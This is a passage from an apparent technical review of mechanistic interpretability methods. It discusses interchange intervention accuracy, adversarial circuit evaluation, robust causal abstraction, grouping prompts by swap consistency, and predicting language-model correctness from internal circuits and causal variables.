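| The search fitted the alignment too closely to the discovery prompts | Search again on a wider mix of contexts, then test on a context left out of the mix | One alignment works on both old and new prompts |
| The model uses another mechanism | Learn one alignment per context and score each in both contexts | Each alignment works in its own context and fails in the other |

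Reading the network's answers takes only a few minutes and can reveal scoring errors. For example, if the network outputs "yes" but the evaluation code accepts only "Yes", the code will count every successful swap as a failure.

Suppose the IIA for "above the lower bound" falls from 0.86 to 0.55 when the amount comes before the bracket (invented figures). The variable may have moved, so researchers should score the same rotation at the later tokens, where the network has processed the bracket. If the IIA is 0.84 at the end of the bracket, the comparison has probably moved there. Because they picked the best of many places, they should confirm the score on fresh prompts.

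The last two causes are the hardest to tell apart. Makou and colleagues trained small models on two rules, and their results show what to expect when a model has two real mechanisms. Circuits transferred well between prompts with the same cue and badly between prompts with different cues, even though the cue was a single token and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. A circuit fitted too closely to its discovery prompts would also have failed on new prompts with the same cue.

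The model could produce even this pattern with the same algorithm if it stores the same variable in different directions. To show that the algorithm differs, researchers need a second causal model that predicts the answers after swaps in the new context better than the first does.

### Searching for the worst prompts

A transfer test on chosen contexts can only reveal failures in those contexts. Another approach is to score a very large number of prompts and study the worst results. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an early example, did this for three published circuits in models that were small even then. One circuit completes the sentences about John and Mary. Another completes a range of years, such as "from 1694 to 16…", with a later year. The third names the next parameter in a Python function's description.

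They compared the full probability distributions of the model and the circuit using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_{t} p_{\text{model}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}(t)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(t)}$$

where *t* runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000.

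They disabled the rest of the model by inserting activity from a corrupted prompt. In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt shared irrelevant details with the original, such as the place and the object, while free pairs could combine any corrupted prompt with any original. They scored a million pairs of each kind.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Free: mean | Free: 99th percentile | Free: worst |
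|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for years is the only one without serious failures in the matched pairs. In each of the ten worst matched pairs listed for the name circuit, GPT-2 ranks the correct name above the giver's, but the circuit does the reverse. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. GPT-2 predicts Stephen as the recipient, while the circuit predicts Jacob.

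Eight of those ten sentences are about a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The researchers suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. This is a reasonable guess, but four of the ten worst free pairs involve a basketball. Because the idea came from the failures, a proper test would need new sentences, some with roses and love letters and others with hammers and stamps.

The free pairs are harder to interpret. In the worst pair's corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam went to a garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. The circuit's top answer is "them", which suits the corrupted sentence much better than the original. That answer seems to have come from the inserted activity. This couldn't happen if the circuit contained everything that matters, so it counts against the circuit. But the figures for the matched pairs are probably a better guide to how well the circuit describes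 GPT-2 on ordinary prompts.

A search like this finds the worst prompts in the sample, but worse ones may exist outside it. It can still bound how common bad results are. The largest of 59 independent divergences is an upper bound for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that required 59 passes to limit the failure rate to 5%. With 1,282 results, researchers can get a tighter bound by using the value at the sample's 96th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 results when the margin is similarly small. The main experiment's million pairs combine only 1,000 originals with 1,000 corrupted prompts, so the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent results.

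The ranking also depends on the score. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a version of faithfulness for single prompts that penalises a circuit equally for being too weak or too strong:

$$F_{\text{deviation}} = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{model})-m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\;1\right)$$

where *m*(corrupted) is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. This measure would not reward the GPT-2 name circuit for doing the task better than GPT-2 does. But it can't rank severe failures, because it never falls below 0. On one multiple-choice question, the circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.14, and on another by 1.09. Both circuits got 0, because the model's own gain over the corrupted prompt was smaller than the difference each time.

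### Training for the worst case

Researchers can also try to prevent failures during training. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, start with a detailed causal model and a simple one of the same system, and learn a matrix *T* that translates the detailed variables into the simple ones. The random influences on the system have some probability distribution, which they call the environment. Ordinary methods fit *T* to the environment in the training data. Their method, DiRoCA, minimises the error in the worst environment within a distance ε of it:

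$$\min_{T}\;\max_{\rho\,:\,W(\rho,\hat\rho)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\iota}\big[\text{error}(T,\rho,\iota)\big]$$

Here ρ̂ is the observed environment, ι is an intervention, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, a variant of the Earth Mover's Distance that squares each distance moved. The error is how much the result differs when the intervention comes before the translation rather than after it. Training alternates between shifting the data to increase the error and adjusting *T* to reduce it. With ε = 0, this becomes the ordinary method.

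Applying the same idea to IIA would change which alignment one prefers. Suppose one alignment scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 in three contexts, and another scores 0.78 in all three. The first has the higher mean (0.80), but its worst score is lower than the second's.

Felekis and colleagues prove two guarantees. One gives a radius within which the true environment lies with a chosen probability. This radius shrinks slowly as the data grow: with six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as much data, and with the 4,096 activations of one Alpaca vector it would be hopeless. The other guarantee limits the worst-case error:

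$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\iota}\Big[\big(\lVert Z_\iota\rVert + r_{\text{simple}} + r_{\text{detailed}}\,\lVert T\rVert\big)^2\Big]$$

where *Z* is the mismatch on the original data and each *r* is the largest permitted shift at that level. If the mismatch is 2, the permitted shifts are 0.5 and 1, and the size of *T* is 1.5, the squared error is 4 on the original data and at most 16 after any permitted shift. The guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts.

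The main experiment adds noise to the test data. The table gives the average error when every test sample is noisy.

| Method | Battery manufacturing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach with ε = 0 | 320.2 | 22,200.7 |
| Best of three other methods | 357.4 | 470.7 |
| DiRoCA, radius from the theory | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| DiRoCA, best-performing radius | 268.4 | 48.2 |

The improvement on the digits is large. On the battery data, it is small compared with the standard deviations, which are around 150. The theoretical radius gives a fairer comparison than the best-performing one, which could be identified only from the results. In simulations with linear causal models, the ordinary method did slightly better than the robust one on clean data.

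Felekis and colleagues didn't test language models, and their method must be given the causal graphs and the correspondence between interventions. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a prompt has changed, because adding "not" alters only one word but can reverse the task. A practical version for language models might train DAS on several contexts, give the most weight to the context with the lowest IIA, and test the result on contexts left out of training.

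### Grouping prompts by whether swaps succeed

When an alignment has a middling IIA, it may work fairly well everywhere or perfectly on some prompts and badly on others. Li and colleagues developed a method to find out which:

1. Keep the prompts that the model answers correctly, and choose an alignment.
2. Swap the aligned activity between every two prompts, in both directions. A pair is *consistent* if both swaps give the answer that the causal model predicts, for every variable being tested.
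3. Build a graph with one point for each prompt and a line between the two prompts of each consistent pair.
4. Find a large group of prompts in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent. Remove it and search for another, up to a chosen number of groups. The prompts that remain form a group of their own.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an unseen prompt belongs to.

For a group *S* of *n* prompts, the condition in step 4 is

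$$\frac{\text{number of consistent pairs in } S}{n(n-1)/2}\;\ge\;0.98$$

At least 98% of the pairs in a group must be consistent. In groups of ten or fewer, this means every pair, because one failure among 45 pairs is more than 2%. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected prompts. It keeps adding the prompt that leaves the highest share of consistent pairs, stops when any addition would bring that share below 98%, and returns the largest group from the ten attempts.

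With 512 prompts, the method needs about 262,000 swaps, two for each of the 130,816 pairs. It also needs a control for chance, because if half of the pairs were consistent at random, the graph would still contain fully consistent groups of about 13 prompts. Running the same search on a graph with shuffled lines would show how large a group has to be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

#### A formula with two branches

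The expression "(A and B) or C" from earlier shows how the grouping works. Li and colleagues began with the alignment of the final answer that had an IIA of about 0.78. Their causal model had no other variable. If the aligned directions really carry only C, the swaps turn out as follows:

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | C in the source | C in the source |
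| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | C in the source |
| True | False | C in the source | True |

Two prompts with the same value of "A and B" are always consistent. If the values differ, the pair has to pass the tests in the last two rows, one for each direction of the swap. This requires C to be true in both prompts, which happens a quarter of the time. The graph should therefore split into two groups according to the value of "A and B", as the groups that Li and colleagues found do. Classifiers could also recognise the groups on unseen prompts, from the truth values of A, B and C or from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

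Only the group where "A and B" is false gives good evidence about the alignment. There, the final answer varies with C, so success means that the swap transferred the value of C. In the other group the answer is always True, so a swap with no effect would also pass every test.

The split suggested that the causal model needed a variable for "A and B". After adding it, the researchers found a near-perfect alignment for it at position 81 of layer 7 and a weaker one at position 78 of layer 5. Grouping the prompts by the weaker alignment separated them by the value of A. The researchers recovered the whole formula by repeating the method, starting with only the final answer. The result was also evidence against the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which has no step for "A and B". This was a favourable case because the researchers had designed the task and knew which variables to look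 for in the groups.

#### Languages of cities

Li and colleagues also applied the method to the languages of cities in RAVEL, using Llama 3.1 8B. An alignment from multi-task DAS had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out prompts, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. The search found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. They conclude that the alignment represents a few major languages but not language in general.

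A simpler explanation is that the swap hardly does anything. An ineffective swap passes in both directions when two cities share a language, because the causal model predicts no change, and fails when their languages differ. Each consistent group would then contain the cities of a single language, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. The classifier doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it only has to recognise a city's language. Building the same graph with a random rotation would be a simple check.

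#### Positions in a list

The results for lists are more convincing because the swaps predict real changes. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The causal model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. They swapped the whole vector at the last token of layer 15, and 24% of pairs were consistent. The largest group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and most questions about the fourth to the ninth were outside it.

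They then tested two rules for recognising the group on unseen prompts. A rule based on position gave an IIA of 0.90, with 81% of pairs consistent, as expected if the two directions failed independently (0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81). A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reached 0.98, with 97% of pairs consistent. The unseen prompts used the same template, so neither result tests transfer to new wording.

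### When different prompts need different explanations

The failures that Rai and colleagues found between variants of one task suggest that similar prompts can involve different mechanisms. The list task is a good place to examine this, because someone had already studied what the model does in the middle of a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways in which a model could find the answer:

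- The *positional* mechanism stores the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the answer from that position.
- The *lexical* mechanism stores the word in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieves whatever belongs with that word.
- The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself and follows it to that word in the text.

All three give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To separate them, the researchers designed pairs like this one:

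| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Question is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

After a swap at the last token, the positional mechanism predicts jam, because Ann is second in the source. The lexical mechanism predicts ale, because Ann is paired with ale in the base. The reflexive mechanism predicts pie, the answer to the source question. If the swap has no effect, the model still answers tea.

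The pie result is ambiguous, since the swap could have carried over the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. So the researchers also used sources whose answer, such as cod, doesn't occur in the base. When they made the swap at the layer they had been studying, the model did not answer cod, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they made it one layer later, the model did answer cod, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

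In lists of 20, the positional mechanism determined Gemma's answers at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many other answers came from nearby positions, as if the model represented position only roughly. The other two mechanisms compensated, and which of them mattered more depended on the word order within each statement. If the answer comes before the question's word in the statement, the model can't copy that word to the answer's position, because each position can attend only to earlier ones, so it relies on the reflexive mechanism.

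Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three into one causal model, which gives each position *i* in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R]$$

The three mechanisms select the positions *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>*. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on the position, while the other two terms each favour one position only. The researchers fitted the weights to answers after swaps and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the predicted probabilities matched the model's.

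| Causal model | Answer first in its statement | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every position equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

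The paper emphasises that the full model averages 0.95, while exact position, the usual view, averages 0.44. But exact position scores below a uniform guess, largely because it puts all the probability on one place. The bell curve is a fairer version of the positional explanation, and adding the other two mechanisms still clearly improves on it. The scores also describe averages over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so the match on a single prompt could be much worse.

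The pattern recurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put neutral filler sentences between the statements, the same mechanisms remained but their balance changed. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first statement, and the lexical mechanism weakened. The claim that the model mixes three mechanisms therefore generalizes better than the weights assigned to each mechanism.

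#### One circuit for each prompt

Another approach is to trace a separate circuit for each prompt and see whether the circuits form groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++. To find why an attention head attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the output of each earlier component along the directions the head is sensitive to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

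On sentences like those about John and Mary, the circuits formed clear groups. In GPT-2 small the groups depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia 160M on smaller differences in wording. The heads received different signals in different groups, which suggests that the models identify the right name in different ways. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. A circuit described only by its components could therefore seem to hold in German even if an alignment tied to particular directions failed there.

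Circuits for single prompts are also noisy, as Wu and Barez found with a different search method. With 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for one circuit found on the whole dataset. On one prompt, the circuit found on that prompt failed, but circuits found on its paraphrases worked. A poor circuit for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model handles that prompt differently. Stable groups across many prompts are stronger evidence, and swapping signals between the groups would provide stronger evidence still.

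### Combining causal models

If different prompts need different explanations, researchers can use the procedure in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* to combine the explanations into one causal model that uses different variables for different inputs. Inputs that none of the explanations cover are assigned a trivial model, which can't be wrong because it only maps each input to the network's own answer.

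Raising the required accuracy usually moves more inputs to the trivial model, which lowers the coverage. In an invented example, the positional explanation might look like this:

| Required IIA | Positions covered | Share of prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First and last | 20% |
| 0.90 | First three and last | 40% |
| 0.60 | All ten | 100% |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit the model's answers safely may prefer the narrow claim, while someone studying lists in general may learn more from the broad one. Adding a lexical explanation for the middle positions could raise coverage while keeping the standard at 0.90.

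Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a softer version of this idea, in which all three mechanisms contribute to every answer with different weights. This suits a network that blends mechanisms, but makes it harder to tell which explanation applies to a given prompt.

### Choosing the scope after seeing the results

Any explanation looks good if researchers drop the prompts on which it fails. Suppose an alignment has a true IIA of 0.70 in each of 20 contexts, and researchers test 50 pairs per context. The best five contexts will have an average IIA of about 0.78 by chance. Calling those five the scope of the explanation would be a mistake, since their IIA on new pairs would be about 0.70. The partition method is more prone to this error because its search selects groups for their consistency.

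New test prompts remove this advantage. Researchers can use one set of prompts to find the groups, write down a rule for membership, and then score the explanation on another set. The rule must not depend on the results of swaps on the new prompts. It should also be simple, or have a reason behind it. There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more positions from a list of ten, so some arbitrary selection will probably look good on a small sample. "The first three and the last" is more credible because it fits a pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found. The match isn't fully independent confirmation, because the later study set out to reproduce that pattern and the two papers share an author.

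A group of prompts can be uninformative even when the prompts are new. A rule that selects only English-speaking cities would have a high IIA on any number of new prompts, even if the swap did nothing. Scoring a random rotation on the same group would reveal this problem.

Researchers should also report what share of the intended prompts the rule covers, and score the explanation on the prompts outside it. If the IIA on those prompts is just as high, the restriction was unnecessary, but if it is much lower, the rule marks a real limit of the explanation. An IIA of 0.90 on 40% of the intended prompts is a useful result, but it is misleading to report the 0.90 without the 40%.

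A less accurate rule can be more useful if it is easier to apply. In the list experiment, the classifier based on internal features was more accurate than the rule based on position, but using it to check whether the explanation covers a prompt requires running the model on that prompt first. Anyone can apply the position rule just by reading the prompt.

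## Using the explanation to predict behaviour on new prompts

We can also use a rule for where an explanation holds to predict when the model's ordinary answers will be right. If the model solves a task by the mechanism in the explanation, it should usually be right on new prompts where that mechanism works and often wrong where it fails.

Transfer tests predict what happens after researchers have changed the network's activity, so they don't check whether an explanation predicts the unaltered model's behaviour on new prompts. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, argue that researchers should also judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's answers to unseen inputs. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, because an alignment can work even on prompts that the model answers wrongly, as the alignment in Alpaca did on many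 prompts.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes predicting a system's behaviour in advance as more desirable than monitoring it, but harder. Most of the methods below fall between prediction and monitoring. Researchers run the model on a new prompt, examine its internal activity, and predict whether its answer is right without looking up the correct answer.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

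*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Every problem is written both in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits and far lower in words.

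The researchers wanted to know whether a model succeeds in words when it uses the same units as in digits. The units are the neurons of the MLP blocks at the last token of the prompt. They measured this in five steps:

1. Run the model on a problem and on a version with the signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. Record its answer to each, right or wrong.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second. Rescale this preference, *M*, so that it is 0 on the flipped prompt and 1 on the original.
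3. Use the gradient to estimate each unit's contribution to *M*.
4. Average the contributions over the problems in digits and keep the top 1% of units. This is the numeric circuit, *S*.
5. For each problem in words, add up the contributions of the units in *S*. The sum is the problem's *loading* on the numeric circuit.

With *a<sub>i</sub>* for the activation of unit *i*,

$$\text{loading}=\sum_{i\in S}\big(a_i(\text{original})-a_i(\text{flipped})\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

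where the gradient comes from the flipped prompt. A loading of 0.4 means, roughly, that copying these units' activity from the original prompt into the flipped one would restore 40% of the preference. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it needs no answer key and still works when the model is mostly wrong.

| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
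| Average overlap with the numeric circuit (Jaccard index) | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Models in which loading significantly predicts right answers | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Median correlation of loading with right answers | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The first two rows have the same order, and this was true in every model. Two random sets of 1% of the units would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. But there are only three formats, and the models got most of the problems in words wrong. This could itself have reduced the overlap, because the circuits for those problems come largely from failed attempts.

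The third row compares only 13 models, so the 95% interval for the English correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.92. The Italian correlation isn't statistically significant. Larger models might both calculate better and share more units between formats, so size could explain part of the relationship.

The last two rows are the most useful because they concern individual problems. The relationship is widespread but modest, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variance in whether an answer is right.

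To check the gradient estimates, De Varda and colleagues copied the numeric circuit's activity into the flipped prompts. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more often right on problems where this restored more of the preference, and the correlation was significant in 32. Copying the same number of random units in each layer gave much weaker correlations.

The numeric circuit also has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on 1,600 correctly answered problems predicted success on problems written in words with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. The correlations were only −0.05 to 0.11 for a circuit found on 400 wrongly answered problems. The smaller sample is noisier, so a circuit from 400 correctly answered problems would have been a fairer comparison.

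#### Comparison with probes and confidence

A method that takes less work might predict the answers just as well. One candidate is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect information in a model's activity. De Varda and colleagues trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise right answers, using 2,000 other problems in digits. They also tried two measures of the model's confidence: the average log probability of its answer, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

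The usual measure of such predictions is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on problems written in digits, but on problems written in words, the loading explained at least as much of the variance as either probe. The probes had presumably learned signs of success that are partly specific to digits.

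Entropy accounted for more of the variance in correctness than the loading did in all three languages: 11.9% against 11.0% in English, 20.4% against 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% against 6.0% in Italian. Entropy is probably the better starting point for anyone who only wants to flag likely errors. The loading still improved the prediction when the other four measures were included, so it isn't just another measure of confidence.

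The comparison with probes also depends on the available data. The probes were not trained on problems written in words, and someone with a few hundred labelled Spanish problems could train a new one. The loading needs no labels, but it needs both a format in which the model is reliable and a contrasting version of each prompt.

### Failure is easier to predict than success

The models' accuracy was near zero when the loading was low, and a high loading came with better accuracy but a less certain outcome. An invented example with 1,000 English problems illustrates this. Accuracy in the example is 36%, close to the median, and "engaged" means that the loading is above a threshold chosen beforehand.

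| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric circuit engaged | 345 | 405 | 750 |
| Numeric circuit not engaged | 15 | 235 | 250 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

When the circuit isn't engaged, the prediction that the model will answer wrongly holds for 94% of prompts (235 of 250), but when it is engaged, the prediction that the model will answer correctly holds for only 46% (345 of 750). The correlation between engagement and success is 0.36 here, so the measured median of 0.38 is consistent with predictions that are much less accurate when the circuit is engaged.

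These percentages need to be compared with the overall accuracy of 36%. Predicting failure on every problem would already be correct 64% of the time, and knowing that the circuit is idle makes a prediction of failure 30 percentage points more accurate. When the circuit is engaged, the chance of a right answer rises by only 10 points, from 36% to 46%. In Italian, where the median accuracy is 6.8%, predicting failure every time would be correct for about 93% of problems in a typical model, so a high success rate in predicting failures supports the explanation only if it exceeds that figure.

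The table is consistent with the circuit being necessary but not sufficient, because the circuit is engaged for 96% of the right answers. To test necessity directly, researchers could disable the circuit on the 345 problems in the first cell and see whether the model fails. Copying activity into flipped prompts doesn't test necessity.

In the 405 cases where the circuit was engaged but the answer was wrong, something else seems to have failed, such as the reading of a number word. The 15 right answers given without the circuit engaged are unlikely to be lucky guesses, since a sum of large numbers has many possible answers. The model may have another way of solving those problems, or the threshold may be too high.

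### Predicting from the variables of a causal model

A loading shows whether the model uses certain units, but not what they compute. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started instead from causal models proposed in earlier work and used DAS to find those models' variables in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then used two methods to predict whether Llama would answer correctly.

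*Counterfactual simulation* uses swaps:

1. Learn the alignment on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
3. Use the new prompt as the source and several of the familiar prompts as bases. Swap the aligned directions into each base.
4. Check how often, or with what probability, each base then gives the answer that the causal model predicts. If the variable simply is the answer, this is the answer the model gave to the new prompt.
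5. Average over the bases. A high average predicts that the answer to the new prompt is right.

The idea is that a variable should work in any base if the model computes it clearly, but not if the computation is muddled. Each prediction takes one extra run per base.

*Value probing* does not need these runs. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the aligned directions, again using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to its top choice. A low score means the activity lies between two known values or away from all of them.

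Huang and colleagues used five tasks: the pricing task, finding the name that occurs once, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. They tested every method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

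The next table shows one prompt change per task. Each cell gives the AUROC on familiar prompts, then on changed prompts. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and is trained on labelled right and wrong answers. The confidence column uses the best of four versions each time.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing: another currency symbol | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.86 |
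| Names: Chinese names | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cities: examples only from Suriname | 0.84, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| MMLU: an added option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe was about as good as counterfactual simulation, and it was better on the pricing task. On changed prompts, the probe often lost most of its advantage over guessing, and counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The city task was harder for the model when the examples in the prompt came from Suriname (72% of countries named correctly) than when they came from Vietnam (89%). One version of the confidence score fell from 0.90 with the Vietnam examples to 0.69 with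 the Suriname ones, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

The methods differ in several respects, so this table can't show that the causal role of the directions explains the difference in results. A cleaner comparison uses the same method and varies only where it reads. For the pricing, name and city tasks, an ordinary probe had a higher AUROC on all six changes when it read the location of a causal variable instead of the last token. But on the reworded name task, a probe on activity outside the causal model did better than both (0.75, against 0.67 and 0.44).

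For simple tasks, these predictions matter mainly as a test of the explanation. The causal model for the pricing task already computes the right answer to every prompt, so the network's errors can be found without looking at its activity. The predictions could be more useful for MMLU, where the causal model only tracks the position of the chosen option and can't answer the question, but they were only slightly better there than predictions based on the network's confidence.

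#### The same methods on program code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried both methods on models that judge their own programs. The variable was the model's Yes or No verdict, and they used DAS to search for it in six directions at the last token of the prompt. They learned the alignment on programs in one language and predicted which verdicts would be right in another.

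In Qwen3-Coder-30B, both methods had an average AUROC of 0.73 on new languages, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Value probes on random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of directions mattered, not just their small number. In gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative. When the researchers trained on one collection of Python problems and tested on another, no method worked reliably. The advantage Huang and colleagues found therefore carries over to some models and some kinds of new prompts, but not all.

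### Circuit stability

Circuits may also help predict which kinds of problem are hard for a model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For every subtask, Sun estimated the importance of each connection in Gemma 2 2B, then compared the subtasks' importance rankings using Spearman's correlation. A model is *circuit-stable* if these rankings are similar across subtasks.

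The subtasks formed about five groups at a correlation threshold of 0.6. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than a prediction for individual problems. Sun compared circuits with accuracy on the same subtasks, and didn't use one set of subtasks to predict accuracy on another. Different rankings also needn't mean different accuracy. Llama's circuits for adding two and three numbers shared few connections, yet each worked equally well on the other's problems.

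In a second experiment, Sun added brackets to logical expressions. When the expressions contained only "not", phi-1.5 used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. When they also contained "and", the circuit again differed but accuracy was stable. Sun's explanation is that brackets can change the meaning of expressions with "and" but not of those with only "not". That is reasonable, but if a change of circuit can be a good or a bad sign, researchers should state which they expect before measuring accuracy.

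### When a good prediction has another cause

An internal measure can predict right answers just because it tracks how hard the problem is. In an invented example, half of the problems involve adding two numbers and half involve adding three. The model solves 60% of the two-number problems, which all have a loading of 0.5, and 10% of the three-number problems, which all have a loading of 0.2. Within each kind, the loading can't be used to predict which answers are right. Over all the problems, its correlation with success is still 0.52, higher than the median that de Varda and colleagues measured in English.

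Some of the problems also have two numbers and others three, so difficulty may account for some of the correlation. Comparing the circuit with random units doesn't rule this out, because most random units hardly affect the answer and would make poor predictors anyway. A circuit for an unrelated task would be a better control. Researchers could also compare the same sum in several languages. If the model solves 44 + 22 in Spanish but not in Italian, the loading should be higher in Spanish.

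Campos and colleagues made this kind of comparison by calculating the AUROC using only pairs of programs for the same problem, since each model wrote up to ten programs per problem. For Qwen3-Coder on new languages, this lowered the score of both causal methods from 0.73 to about 0.62, the same as for the ordinary probe. The causal methods' advantage came mainly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable, and hardly at all from telling right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem.

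Even a measure that predicts well at equal difficulty may play no part in producing the answer. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets. Each string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a model could learn to check nesting or just to count. New strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but incorrect nesting, show which rule a model uses.

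Some attention heads tracked nesting on the familiar strings, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when Li and colleagues made all heads attend evenly to every earlier token, models with the most common type of these heads followed the rule more often. These heads were a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though their attention pattern made the model follow it less often. This may not matter to someone choosing between models, but it matters for a causal explanation, which is meant to identify the parts that produce the behaviour.

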